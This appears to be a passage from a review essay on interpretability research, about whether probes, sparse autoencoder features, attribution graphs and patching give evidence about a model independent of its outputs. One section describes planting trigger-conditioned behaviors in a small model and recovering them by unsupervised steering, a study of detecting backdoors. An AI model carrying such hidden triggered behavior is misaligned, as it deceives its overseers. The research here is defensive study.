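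If the first two inputs are 3 and 5, the units are 0 and 2. If both inputs are 4, both units are 0. The units are equal exactly when the inputs are equal, so together they show whether the first pair matches. We can see this from the formulas without running the network.

Researchers could do something similar for GPT-2's earliest heads. Head 0.1, one of the Duplicate Token Heads, is in the first layer, so its queries and keys depend only on the words and their positions. Let $e_a$ and $e_b$ be the starting vectors of two words, and let $W_Q$ and $W_K$ be the matrices that produce the head's queries and keys. Leaving out positions and rescaling, the head's raw score for attending from $a$ to $b$ is proportional to

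$$(W_Q\, e_a) \cdot (W_K\, e_b)$$

A head that detects repeated words should give high scores when $a$ and $b$ are the same word, and a researcher could check this for the whole vocabulary. The weights are less informative for later heads, because their input sums contributions from many earlier components, and the weights alone don't show which contributions will be present.

An algorithm's variables are also harder to locate in a trained network than in one built by hand. Geiger and colleagues describe researchers who trained a network on the same kind of task and could not match groups of its units to the variables of the proposed algorithm. The researchers succeeded only after rotating the activation space, so that each variable corresponded to a mixture of units.

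Tracr, a tool that compiles a program into a transformer's weights, avoids this difficulty. The programmer decides what each variable means, and Tracr gives each variable its own orthogonal subspace of the residual stream. If the program counts how often a word occurs, the researcher knows which directions hold the count. They can patch one variable and measure the effect on another without looking at the output.

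Compiled networks therefore provide the clearest examples of states whose meaning doesn't come from outputs, but they are unlike trained networks. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined all 129 Tracr programs in InterpBench, a collection for testing interpretability methods. In 99 of them, the interaction between a component and everything that bypasses it was effectively zero for every component and every pair of inputs. In GPT-2 small, by contrast, this interaction hid most of the effect of Name Mover Head 9.9. Each operation in a compiled network uses only the variables the program gives it, so the effects of separate variables usually add up. A method that reads a compiled network's states correctly may still fail in a network where the effect of one component depends heavily on the others.

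### Calibration and agreement between measures

Each of these sources leaves something open, but several together might support a label better than any one of them. The history of the thermometer, told in the philosopher Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004), shows how this can work. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched how hot things felt, and later used them to correct their sense of touch. Lukewarm water feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a warm one, but a thermometer gives the same reading both times.

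If outputs teach researchers to interpret activations as touch teaches us to interpret sight, they can keep using a label they first learned from the logits, and even trust it over the logits when the two conflict.

Touch was too crude to settle which thermometer was right. Thermometers with different liquids agree at the freezing and boiling points of water because their makers calibrate them at those points, but they disagree in between. When a mercury thermometer shows 50 °C, one filled with alcohol shows 44 and one filled with water shows 26, according to a table from Chang's book in NYU lecture slides. Nobody could check these readings against the true temperature, because they had no other way to measure it.

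The nineteenth-century physicist Henri Victor Regnault instead compared thermometers of the same type with one another and found the air thermometer the most consistent. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* stresses that this was not a final proof, because someone could always vary another detail of the instruments. Scientists had to judge when the agreement was good enough.

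Probes raise the same problem. Two truth probes trained on plainly true and plainly false sentences will agree on those, but they may disagree about half-truths or fiction, and no third instrument can show which is right. Braun and colleagues did something similar to Regnault's test when they retrained sparse autoencoders from different random starts, and found that some kinds gave much more consistent features than others. Consistency makes a measure usable, but it doesn't show that the measure is labeled correctly.

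Psychologists face a related difficulty because they can't observe anxiety directly. In a criterion-oriented study, researchers compare a test with an independent measure of whatever they want to predict. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) consider traits for which no single criterion is good enough. They propose that such a trait gets its meaning from a web of laws that connect it to other traits and to observations. They write that we will be able to say "what anxiety is" once we know all the laws that involve it.

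*ALIGNS* (2025), which applies their idea to questionnaires, gives the example of a new statement, "my life was empty". If people's answers to it closely follow their answers to established questions about depression, it takes on the meaning of those questions. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) adds that although traits get their identity from their role in the web, observable data have to anchor the web itself.

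For a Name Mover Head, the web of findings would include its attention weights, its copy score and its response to the S-Inhibition Heads, none of which involves the model finishing a sentence. These findings could have conflicted. The Negative Name Mover Heads also attend to names, but their matrices lower the score of the name they attend to. A researcher who looked only at attention would have given both kinds of head the same label.

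Agreement between measures is strong evidence for a label only if the measures could fail separately. Suppose a correct label passes any one check 90% of the time and a wrong label passes it 30% of the time. Passing one check multiplies the odds that the label is right by 3. Passing three checks that fail independently multiplies the odds by 27. If the three checks always pass or fail together, passing all of them is no stronger evidence than passing one.

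Internal measurements can share a cause of error in several ways. Probes at layers 5 and 8 may agree only because the residual stream carries the same vector past both. Two probes trained on the same sentences may both detect familiarity instead of truth if the true sentences are also the more familiar ones. Labels can also be circular. Wang and colleagues named the S-Inhibition Heads for their effect on the Name Mover Heads. If they had named the Name Mover Heads only for responding to the S-Inhibition Heads, the two labels would have supported each other without any evidence that the heads had anything to do with names.

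### Testing a self-report without judging its content

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, tried to measure whether a model's description of itself comes from the same internal source as the behavior it describes. They trained Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, to make choices for 100 fictitious characters, such as Gregor Samsa buying a washing machine. Each character had hidden weights $p_1$ to $p_5$, between −100 and 100, for five attributes such as noise and price. The model learned to prefer the option with the higher score

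$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i\, \frac{x_i - a_i^{\min}}{a_i^{\max} - a_i^{\min}}$$

where $x_i$ is the option's value on attribute $i$, and $a_i^{\min}$ and $a_i^{\max}$ are the ends of that attribute's range. The training examples contained only choices, never the weights. In a separate conversation, Atkinson and colleagues then asked the model how heavily it had weighed each attribute.

At an early checkpoint, the model's choices correlated with the hidden weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. At a later checkpoint, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. Because the later reports could have been accurate by coincidence, the researchers wanted to know whether the choices and the reports had a common cause.

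They froze both versions of the model and trained a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, on top of each. Each adapter learned the preferences of one new character. They kept 32 pairs of models in which both models chose well but only the one built on the later version reported its preferences accurately. For each model, they then estimated how much every part of the adapter contributed to the choices and to the reports. They did this by scaling the adapter up from zero and tracing the change in the model's predictions back to the adapter's parts.

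The two sets of scores had an average cosine similarity of 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the others. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.16 to 0.36. Reports relied most on layer 38 in both groups, while choices relied most on layer 38 in the accurate reporters and layer 49 in the others.

Because these scores are only estimates, Atkinson and colleagues also intervened. They ranked the adapter's weight matrices by importance for one task, switched on only the top $k$, and tested the model on the other task. The share of the adapter's effect that this recovered was

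$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{KL}(f \,\Vert\, f_k)}{\mathrm{KL}(f \,\Vert\, f_0)}$$

where $f$ is the model's predictions with the full adapter, $f_k$ its predictions with $k$ matrices, and $f_0$ its predictions with none. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices to recover the same share.

The comparison doesn't require anyone to understand a report. Atkinson and colleagues note that it would still work if the model reported its preferences in a language the researchers didn't speak. The method does use outputs, since the scores trace changes in the model's predictions, but it treats them as numbers and doesn't interpret them.

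Outputs matter more for checking that the method works. The researchers sorted the models into accurate and inaccurate reporters by comparing the models' reports with their choices. They acknowledge that nobody can validate an internal measure without a setting where the truth is known. As with the thermometer, they calibrated the measure in a setting where they could check it, hoping to use it where the truth is unknown.

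The scores also varied a lot within each group, so they distinguish groups of models better than individual ones, and a low score is weak evidence against a report. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that when a model with a low score reports accurately, it may be right for reasons unrelated to how it chooses. All the accurate reporters in this comparison came from the later version of the model, so the difference in similarity may partly reflect longer training.

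### Matching any network to any algorithm

Most of these arguments assume that researchers have some way to read a variable from a network's activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if researchers may choose any way they like, almost any network can be matched to any algorithm that gives the same answers. In the terms of causal abstraction, the match is perfect, even when researchers swap the algorithm's intermediate variables between inputs.

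The proof depends mainly on two properties of the network. No two inputs produce the same activation in a layer, and every possible answer has some activation in each layer that produces it. Because of the first property, an activation identifies its input, so a complicated enough function can calculate from it any variable that the algorithm uses at that point. After a swap, the researcher has to turn the new value back into an activation. The second property guarantees that some activation produces the right answer, so the researcher can define the function to return it. The proof also assumes that there are countably many inputs, as there are for text, and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

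Sutter and colleagues tested this on sentences like the one about Mary and John, using Pythia, a family of open language models. Their algorithm had one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. A flexible map, itself a small neural network, reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% on models with random weights. It could also match the algorithm to models with 31 million and 70 million parameters, which never learned the task.

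The strongest objection to the idea that later states get their meaning from their relations to other states comes from networks with random weights. If a flexible enough map can find the right relations in such a network, having those relations can't be what gives a state its meaning. Geiger and colleagues compare this result to an older argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, ordinary physical objects count as running any program. Later philosophers tried to block that argument by requiring the object to have the program's causal structure, but the random network meets that requirement too.

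The result doesn't favor measuring outputs either. Sutter and colleagues trained their maps by comparing the network's final answers with the algorithm's, so the false matches passed an output test.

### The cost of restricting the map

The natural reply is to count only simple maps. Most researchers already allow only linear maps, usually rotations of the activation space. In the Pythia experiments, linear maps did not produce the same false matches. The linear maps' accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task, and came close to perfect only at the end of training.

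The restriction works only if networks store variables linearly. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that do not. When these networks memorize a sequence, the direction of an activation stores the symbol and its size stores the position, so a linear map can't separate the two. Geiger and colleagues know of no confirmed case of such nonlinear storage in a large pretrained language model, although some of those models have features that need more than one dimension. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, because a match means nothing without a restriction, but a restriction makes the match depend on an assumption about how networks store information, and researchers have no principled way to choose that assumption.

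Linear maps can also find variables that the network doesn't use. *Parasite Features* explains how, and its example of the extra gender neuron is easy to put into numbers. Suppose an activation consists of $g$, which is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one and affects nothing later, and $n$, which makes the next verb plural when it is above zero. For "The man next to the counter", $g = -1$ and $n = -1$. For "The woman next to the counter", $g = 1$ and $n = -1$. The model continues with "is" both times. A linear map can describe the same activation as

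$$u = g, \qquad v = n - 2g$$

For the man, $u = -1$ and $v = 1$. Suppose a researcher replaces $u$ with the woman's value of 1 and leaves $v$ alone. Translating back gives $n = v + 2u = 3$, so the model writes "are". This happens because the map changes $n$ whenever the researcher changes $u$, but it looks as if the network uses gender to choose between singular and plural.

Sutter and colleagues found such a map in Pythia-1B, and something similar in a more realistic case. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers correctly more than 99% of the time, but rotations can't reliably locate a variable for carrying the one. When the researchers allowed a rotation followed by any invertible linear map on two coordinates, they found a variable that controlled the carrying. But removing those two dimensions lowered accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, and removing two random dimensions left it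 at 99.1%. This is strong but not conclusive evidence that the model doesn't use the variable, because, as Sutter and colleagues note, later components may have made up for the loss.

They also compared two directions inside the map, the one along which the inputs differ and the one that changes the output. The two could be lined up for the number of a sentence's subject, a variable the model does use, but they were at right angles for the carrying variable. The angle between them exposes a false match, but the researchers needed outputs to find one of the two directions.

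Geiger and colleagues would rather judge a map by how well it generalizes. They accept that a flexible map lets a researcher control the network, but they doubt that it explains much unless it also predicts what happens on new inputs. The flexible maps in the Pythia experiments failed this test on sentences with names that had not appeared in training.

This standard usually requires outputs after all, because Geiger and colleagues want to predict what the system will do. A researcher could instead require a map to predict later activations on new inputs, but would then need another map to interpret those activations. Bae avoided this problem by fitting a truth direction on sums and testing it on logic puzzles, with the right answers computed by arithmetic and exhaustive search, so the test of generalization didn't depend on the models' outputs. This is possible only for properties that people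 can work out from the input.

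## How well internal labels and internal changes predict outputs

Researchers can label a feature without looking at the model's outputs, then alter the feature and check whether the label predicts how the output changes. Internal evidence depends less on behavior if such labels are usually right, while usually wrong labels would support the view that the dependence is only postponed. Researchers can test changes in later activations in a similar way, even without labels, since those changes may also predict changes in the output.

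### Features that track inputs and features that drive outputs

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, tested how well the texts that activate a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature predict the effect of steering with it. They sampled 100 features from each layer of two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and used the logit lens to list the 20 tokens that each feature promotes most. The logit lens is a shortcut that multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits, so it uses only the network's weights.

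They then gave each feature two scores. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are also on its list. For the output score, they amplified the feature while the model read the neutral prompt "In my experience," and found the listed token that ranked highest among the model's predictions for the next word. From this token they computed

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

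where $r$ is the token's rank, $p$ is its probability and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is $P$ with the feature amplified minus $P$ without. For a token near the top of the ranking, $P$ is almost the same as its probability.

Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the network, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, this pattern reversed, and in the layers between, both scores were low.

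One feature in layer 8 activates on the word "primary", and the tokens it favors are versions of the same word, but its output score is only 0.000005. When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". The list of favored tokens predicted the wrong word. The label "the current word is 'primary'" did better, because someone who knew which word usually follows "primary" could have predicted the text from it. By contrast, a feature in layer 22 that favors "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

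In a broader test of steering, Arad and colleagues amplified features while the model continued 50 short openings, and counted the listed tokens in each continuation. The average count across all features was 0.5 to 0.6. It rose to between 1.1 and 1.4 when they kept only features with an output score of at least 0.9, but did not change significantly when they removed the same number of features at random. The output score and the count overlap, though, because the score is based on whether a listed token becomes likely.

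AxBench is a more independent test, which grades steered text on whether it expresses the intended concept, reads fluently and follows instructions. In the larger Gemma 2 model, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average grade from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. These are gains of 1.9 and 1.2 times over the unfiltered features. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement because they compare their results with the grades previously published with the benchmark for sparse autoencoders, 0.191 and 0.140. They conclude that the inputs that activate a feature do little to predict whether it will be good for steering.

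Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, judge labels based on inputs a little more favorably. They had a language model describe features from different kinds of evidence: the texts that activate the feature, the tokens it promotes under the logit lens, or the tokens whose logits change most when researchers amplify it. They tested each description in two ways. In the input test, another language model used the description to write some sentences that should activate the feature and some that should not, and the description passed if the first group activated the feature more. In the output test, the studied model wrote text while the researchers amplified either this feature or one of two random ones. A judge model then picked the text that best matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of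 the time.

Descriptions based on activating texts usually did best on the input test and worst on the output test. For features in the residual stream of the smaller Gemma 2 model, they passed the output test 49.2% of the time, compared with 56.5% for descriptions based on the logit lens and 54.9% for those based on amplifying the feature. Descriptions made without any outputs still predicted outputs better than chance. The test is fairly easy, however, because a vague description may be enough to tell text steered by the feature from text steered by two random features. Descriptions that combined evidence from inputs and outputs did best overall on both tests.

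The texts that activate a feature and the feature's effect on outputs often reveal different aspects of it. One feature activates on text about competition in business and finance, and amplifying it pushes the model toward the concept of war. Together these suggest a feature for phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither kind of evidence would reveal alone. For 100 features, Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared descriptions based on activating texts with those based on the logit lens, using only descriptions that had passed the tests. They judged 41% of the pairs similar and found no clear relation in 13%. In the rest, the descriptions complemented each other or the logit lens gave a more general version of the same concept.

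A feature's effect on outputs can also help predict what activates it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote prompts for features that had never been active on a large collection of texts, using the tokens that those features promote or suppress. The prompts activated 62% of the features in the residual stream and 9.1% of the features in the perceptrons' outputs.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) proposes using the weights to find what a feature recognizes, by comparing its directions with the matrix that produces the tokens' starting vectors, and what it promotes, by comparing them with the output matrix. This needs no text, but the "primary" feature shows that the favored tokens can mislead in early layers, where the rest of the network still has to process what the feature adds. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that a list of tokens also may not describe features that words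 don't easily express, such as those for positions. The position signal that Wang and colleagues found in the S-Inhibition Heads would be hard to label this way.

### Labels from connections to later features

If the rest of the network determines what a feature does, the feature's connections to later features should help predict its effect. Goel, Kauvar and Turner tested this at the AI company Anthropic in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (2026), and they describe the results as preliminary.

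Their features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a type of dictionary that *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses to study how features affect one another. A transcoder learns to predict, from a perceptron's input, what the perceptron will add to the residual stream, using only a few active features at a time. In the cross-layer version, a feature can help predict the perceptron's output in its own layer and every later layer.

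Goel and colleagues asked a model to name the color of grass in one word and found two features that looked almost the same. Both were active on the same word of the prompt, responded to text about green, often in computer code, and promoted words for green. Suppressing Feature B changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing Feature A did not change it.

To compare their connections, the researchers started from the virtual weight $V_{ij}$, the dot product of what an earlier feature $i$ writes to the residual stream and the direction that a later feature $j$ reads. The virtual weight alone is a poor guide. Millions of features share the same stream, so two features that are never active together can have a large weight between them that never affects anything. Ameisen and colleagues therefore multiply it by a measure of how active the two features are together on ordinary text:

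$$V^{\text{TWERA}}_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}$$

Here $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the activations of features $i$ and $j$, and TWERA stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution. Suppose feature $j$ has activations of 1 and 3 on two texts, and feature $i$ has activations of 0 and 4 on the same texts. Then $\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]$ is 6 and $\mathbb{E}[a_j]$ is 2, so a virtual weight of 0.5 gives a score of 1.5. If the two features were never active together, the score would be 0 regardless of the virtual weight.

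The formula uses only weights and activations. It leaves out effects that pass through attention heads, handles suppression poorly, and can give a high score to a pair of features with a tiny virtual weight if they are often active together.

Feature A's strongest connections were to features for hexadecimal color codes, such as one that predicts the next digits of a code. Feature B's were to features for naming colors, including one that makes the model say "green". This suggested that Feature A should matter for a different question, one about hexadecimal codes. When the researchers asked for the hexadecimal value of green, suppressing Feature A changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue). The label based on Feature A's internal connections had correctly predicted this output, which had not been used to create the label.

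**The test on ten groups.** Goel and colleagues then collected 10 groups of three to five features that looked alike, where suppressing only one feature in each group affected the answer to a given prompt. They asked a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, to rank the features in each group from most to least likely to be the causal one, and varied the information it received. It ranked each group several times, so that the causal feature appeared in every position of the list twice. The score was the normalized rank of the causal feature:

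$$\frac{\text{predicted rank} - 1}{\text{number of candidates} - 1}$$

A score of 0 means Opus always put the causal feature first, and random guessing would give an average of 0.5. The last column shows each score as an average position in a group of five.

| Information about each feature | Normalized rank | Position among five |
|---|---|---|
| Activating examples | 0.457 | 2.8 |
| Activating examples and favored output words | 0.446 | 2.8 |
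| Activating examples and downstream features | 0.381 | 2.5 |
| All of these | 0.355 | 2.4 |

Downstream features helped more than favored output words did, but even with all the information, Opus 4.7 did only modestly better than guessing. The test was also small, with only 10 groups. If the causal feature moved from last to first place in one group, the average would change by about 0.1, more than the improvement from downstream features. Because the researchers chose groups of features that looked alike, the result for activating examples is probably worse than it would be for features in general.

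The downstream evidence also depends partly on outputs. Feature B's most informative connection was to a feature that makes the model say "green", and researchers usually label such features by the words they promote. Goel and colleagues tested only simple factual answers, apart from an example with features related to "desperation".

### Testing labels by swapping facts

Researchers can test labels on a larger scale by automating the labeling. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, started with attribution graphs, which map how the features active on one prompt contribute to one another and to the answer. Gemma 2 2B completes the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph for this prompt contained 1,182 features after the researchers dropped the least influential ones.

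To label these features, they had a language model write a few related prompts, recorded which words each feature was most active on, and applied fixed rules to the pattern. On the original prompt, for example, one feature was most active on the word "is". Across the other prompts it was active on "is", "the" and "as", but always just before the word "capital", so the rules labeled it as a feature for saying "capital". They then grouped features with the same role and name.

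They tested the groups with 44,596 interventions. To change the answer from one state's capital to another's, they suppressed the groups for the first state, its city or its capital, and amplified the matching groups for the second. A swap succeeded if the model's continuation contained the beginning of the new capital's name. Across all 2,450 pairs among the 50 states, 72.8% of swaps succeeded, compared with 0.7% for random features matched for number and layer. Swaps with the features that had the most influence in the graph succeeded 4.2% of the time, so the labels added information that influence alone did not provide.

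The 72.8% is the share of pairs for which at least one setting worked. For each pair, Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of groups and searched for an amplification strength that gave the right answer. They did the same with the random features. Outputs also influenced which features they labeled, because the graph keeps the features that contribute most to the model's answer. But they labeled those features by when they were active, without using the logits.

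### Predicting whether an effect will be consistent

Even a correct label may not show whether a feature will have the same effect on different inputs. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) argues that researchers should compare a feature's effects on the logits across contexts. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) asks whether researchers can predict, before intervening, how consistent these effects will be.

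Duan steered with 300 features in each of four models and measured the stability of each feature's effect as

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\cos\left(\Delta_i, \bar\Delta\right)\right|$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the change in all the logits on input $i$ and $\bar\Delta$ is the average change. A score of 1 means that the changes on all inputs lie along the same line. Duan also measured spillover, the number of later features that moved by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the effect on the logits.

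Duan fitted a simple statistical model to the measured effects of some features and used it to predict the effects of others. Its inputs were statistics from the unaltered language model, such as how close other features' directions are to a feature's own, which features are active along with it, and which tokens it favors. These predictions were more accurate than ones based only on how often or how strongly a feature is active, though the advantage was weak in Gemma 2 2B.

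The most predictive statistic differed between models. In GPT-2 small it was the crowding of directions, while for spillover in Pythia-70M it was the feature's favored tokens. Duan also used the predictions to pick features that should steer cleanly. In GPT-2 small, the chosen features were more stable and had less spillover. They were reliably better only on stability in Pythia-70M, and only on spillover in Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers can therefore use the effects of some features to predict the effects of others, but they have to recalibrate for each model.

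### Predicted and measured changes inside the network

Attribution graphs predict how altering one feature will change others, and researchers can check these predictions without labeling the features. To build a graph, Ameisen and colleagues use a replacement model, in which transcoder features take the place of the multilayer perceptrons. For a given prompt, they add back the transcoders' errors and hold the attention weights and rescaling factors at their ordinary values. The replacement model then has exactly the same activations and output as the real model on that prompt, but it may respond differently when researchers alter a feature.

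On a fixed prompt, each feature's raw score is a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the network. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of these contributions, scale them so that they add up to one for each feature, and collect them in a matrix $A$. The total influence of one feature on another, along every path, is then

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots$$

The matrix $A$ covers direct connections, $A^2$ covers two-step paths, and so on. If one feature supplies 0.5 of the input to a second, which supplies 0.4 of the input to a third, the path from the first to the third has a strength of 0.2. A direct connection of 0.1 from the first to the third would raise the total influence to 0.3.

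To test the predictions, the researchers removed every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and recorded the relative change in the features downstream. Although self-repair could have weakened the match, the Spearman correlation between predicted influence and actual change was 0.72, where 1 means the two rankings agree completely. The graphs also helped predict outputs, since a feature's total influence on the logits was a better guide to how much removing it changed the model's predictions than its activation or its direct connection to the logits.

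The 0.72 is weaker evidence than it looks. Ameisen and colleagues explain that their interventions are nearly certain to confirm direct effects between features, because the researchers hold attention fixed and the remaining connection is linear. If the graph shows that feature A excites feature B, which excites feature C, the real test is whether suppressing A also affects C and the output. Holding attention fixed also excludes effects that work by changing attention. For example, the S-Inhibition Heads in GPT-2 small change where the Name Mover Heads attend, and this kind of graph would not explain that effect.

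In a separate, more direct test, the researchers made the same change in the replacement model and the real one, then compared how their activations moved. One layer later, the cosine similarity between the two resulting changes was about 0.8, and the normalized squared error was about 0.4. If the error is measured as a fraction of the real change's squared size, a cosine of 0.8 implies an error of at least $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$, so most of the replacement's error at this point comes from the direction of its change rather than the size.

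The errors grew over later layers, and the predicted size of the change was much less accurate than its predicted direction. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this happens because the replacement model holds the rescaling factors fixed. Predictions about nearby features are therefore more reliable than predictions about distant features or the output.

In an experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, feature labels only partly predicted how interventions would change the model's answer. To add 36 and 59, the model uses some features that track the last digit and others that track the approximate total. When the researchers suppressed the features for the last digit 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, keeping the approximate total but ending in the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for the last digit 9 should then have given 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. In many other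 cases, setting a feature to zero did not change the output much, and the researchers had to set it to a negative multiple of its original value.

Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, repeated the comparison in FLUX.1, a model that generates images from text by removing noise over several steps. They selected the 30 most influential features in each of 86 graphs, where each graph explains one feature. They removed these features one at a time from the original model, letting it recompute its attention as usual, and measured the change in the others' raw scores. They reported results separately for image and text because the model processes them in separate streams.

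| Test | Attention | Average Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues, language model | Fixed | 0.72 |
| Mazur and colleagues, image stream | Recomputed | 0.68 |
| Mazur and colleagues, text stream | Recomputed | 0.55 |

The tests differ in other ways too, so the correlations are only roughly comparable. Mazur and colleagues used the graphs from their own case studies, not an independent sample, and the correlations for individual graphs ranged from 0.32 to 0.90. Pairs with similar predicted influence could differ in actual effect by a factor of ten or more. The graphs were better at finding the few strong connections than at ranking the many weak ones.

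They also tested the graphs on finished images. In some experiments, they tried to overcome the model's tendency to give an object a particular color. Altering features chosen from the graph corrected the color more often than altering only the feature that the graph explained. It also destroyed the object less often than altering features chosen only because they were active together. People judged the images without knowing which intervention had produced them.

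### Searching for large changes in later activations

A method from 2024, unsupervised steering, doesn't begin with a label or a prediction. It searches for a vector that changes a later layer as much as possible when researchers add it to an earlier one. For a set of prompts, the objective is

$$\max_{\lVert\theta\rVert = R}\; \sum_i \left(\sum_t \left\lVert Z_{i,t}(\theta) - Z_{i,t}(0)\right\rVert^p\right)^{1/q}$$

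Here $\theta$ is the added vector, $R$ is its fixed length, and $Z_{i,t}(\theta)$ is the later activation at token $t$ of prompt $i$ with the vector added. The settings $p$ and $q$ control how the search combines changes across tokens and prompts. With one prompt and both settings at 2, the objective is the distance between the later activations with and without the vector. The objective contains no logits, words or labels. Different random starting points can lead the search to different vectors, each of which might bring out a different behavior.

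In one test, the developers trained Qwen-1.8B, a small open model, to show its working on arithmetic problems, but to say how much it loves cheese or repeat a hostile phrase for certain numbers. They then searched for 100 vectors using one ordinary problem that did not trigger either behavior. In both versions of the model they tried, at least one vector brought out a planted behavior. Most of the others only made the usual working messier, so a large change in later activations did not guarantee a new kind of answer.

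Another test used an unmodified version of the model and a prompt that led it to answer arithmetic questions immediately. Only 11% of its answers were correct. Seven of 32 vectors made it write out its reasoning first, and one of these vectors raised its accuracy to 63% on new problems of the same kind.

Random vectors of the same length usually left the text unchanged or reworded it. This suggests that the objective finds directions that are important in the network, but the developers based the comparison on their impression of the text and didn't report a count. They also trained the model to swap addition and multiplication in its working for one pair of numbers, and no vector they found elicited this behavior.

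The search used only later activations, but the developers had to read the model's generated text to identify what each vector did. They also had to consider the text when choosing the length $R$, because a vector that is too short does nothing interesting and one that is too long produces gibberish. Steering with a large artificial vector might create a behavior instead of revealing one. The planted behaviors help address this worry because the developers knew they were already in the model.

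### What each view can claim

People who think internal measurements give independent evidence can point out that labels based only on inputs predicted outputs better than chance. The fact swaps are a stronger example, although researchers partly used outputs to decide which features to label. Researchers can calibrate a label on some outputs and then use it as evidence about outputs they haven't seen, as with the thermometer.

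A label that works in one setting may not work in another. Birardi and Paulo developed their rules on state capitals and then applied them unchanged to other kinds of facts. Swaps succeeded for 77.8% of pairs when the question was who wrote the book a character appears in, 41.7% when it was who founded the company behind a product, and 18.9% when it was a painter's first name.

This variation supports the view that internal measurements only postpone the dependence on behavior. In each of these studies, researchers learned how far to trust an internal label or search by altering the model and looking at its outputs. Information about outputs also improved the predictions, as when Arad and colleagues filtered features by output score. But the labels predicted outputs better than chance, which we would not expect if a label meant nothing until someone checked it against outputs.

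Downstream connections helped Opus 4.7 more than favored output words did. This is the most relevant result for people who think later states can get their meaning from other sources, because it suggests that a feature's relations to other internal states carry information about its role that the usual descriptions leave out. The improvement was small, however, and some of it may have come from downstream features whose labels name the words they promote. Goel and colleagues could test this by removing those features from the information Opus receives and checking whether the ranking still improves.

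## Whether labels still hold while the network is being altered

Researchers usually label a head, feature or probe by what it responds to on ordinary inputs, then rely on that label while they patch or steer. But these interventions may create a combination of activations that no input would produce, and a head that copies names in ordinary sentences might behave differently in that state. So researchers can agree that a label is right for ordinary inputs and still disagree about whether it holds during the experiment.

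### A patch that takes the wrong route

A patch doesn't have to replace a whole activation. In subspace patching, a researcher picks a direction $v$ of length 1 and replaces only the part of the activation that lies along it:

$$h' = h + (v \cdot h_s - v \cdot h)\,v$$

Here $h$ is the activation on the current input and $h_s$ the one from a different input. If the output changes to the other input's answer, it seems natural to conclude that the network stores the relevant variable along $v$. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, show that this can be wrong. Their example is a network that copies a number $x$ through three hidden units:

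$$H_1 = x, \qquad H_2 = 0, \qquad H_3 = x, \qquad y = -2H_2 + H_3$$

Only $H_3$ carries the number to the output. $H_1$ holds the same number but doesn't affect the output, so Makelov and colleagues call it causally disconnected. $H_2$ is dormant, meaning it could change the output but is 0 on every input.

The direction $v = (1/\sqrt2,\, -1/\sqrt2,\, 0)$ mixes $H_1$ and $H_2$ and leaves out $H_3$. Suppose a researcher runs the network on $x = 1$ and patches along $v$ from a run on $x = 5$.

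1. The two ordinary activations are $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(5, 0, 5)$.
2. Their readings along $v$ are $1/\sqrt2$ and $5/\sqrt2$. The whole difference comes from $H_1$.
3. The patch adds this difference along $v$, which means adding $(2, -2, 0)$. The activation becomes $(3, -2, 1)$.
4. The output is $-2 \times (-2) + 1 = 5$.

The patched network gives exactly the answer for $x = 5$, and the patch works equally well for any other pair of inputs. Yet $v$ doesn't include the one unit that the network normally uses to compute its answer. The patch takes information from the disconnected unit and uses it to set the dormant unit to a value that no input produces. Patching $H_1$ alone, patching $H_2$ alone, or replacing both with their values from the other run leaves the output at 1.

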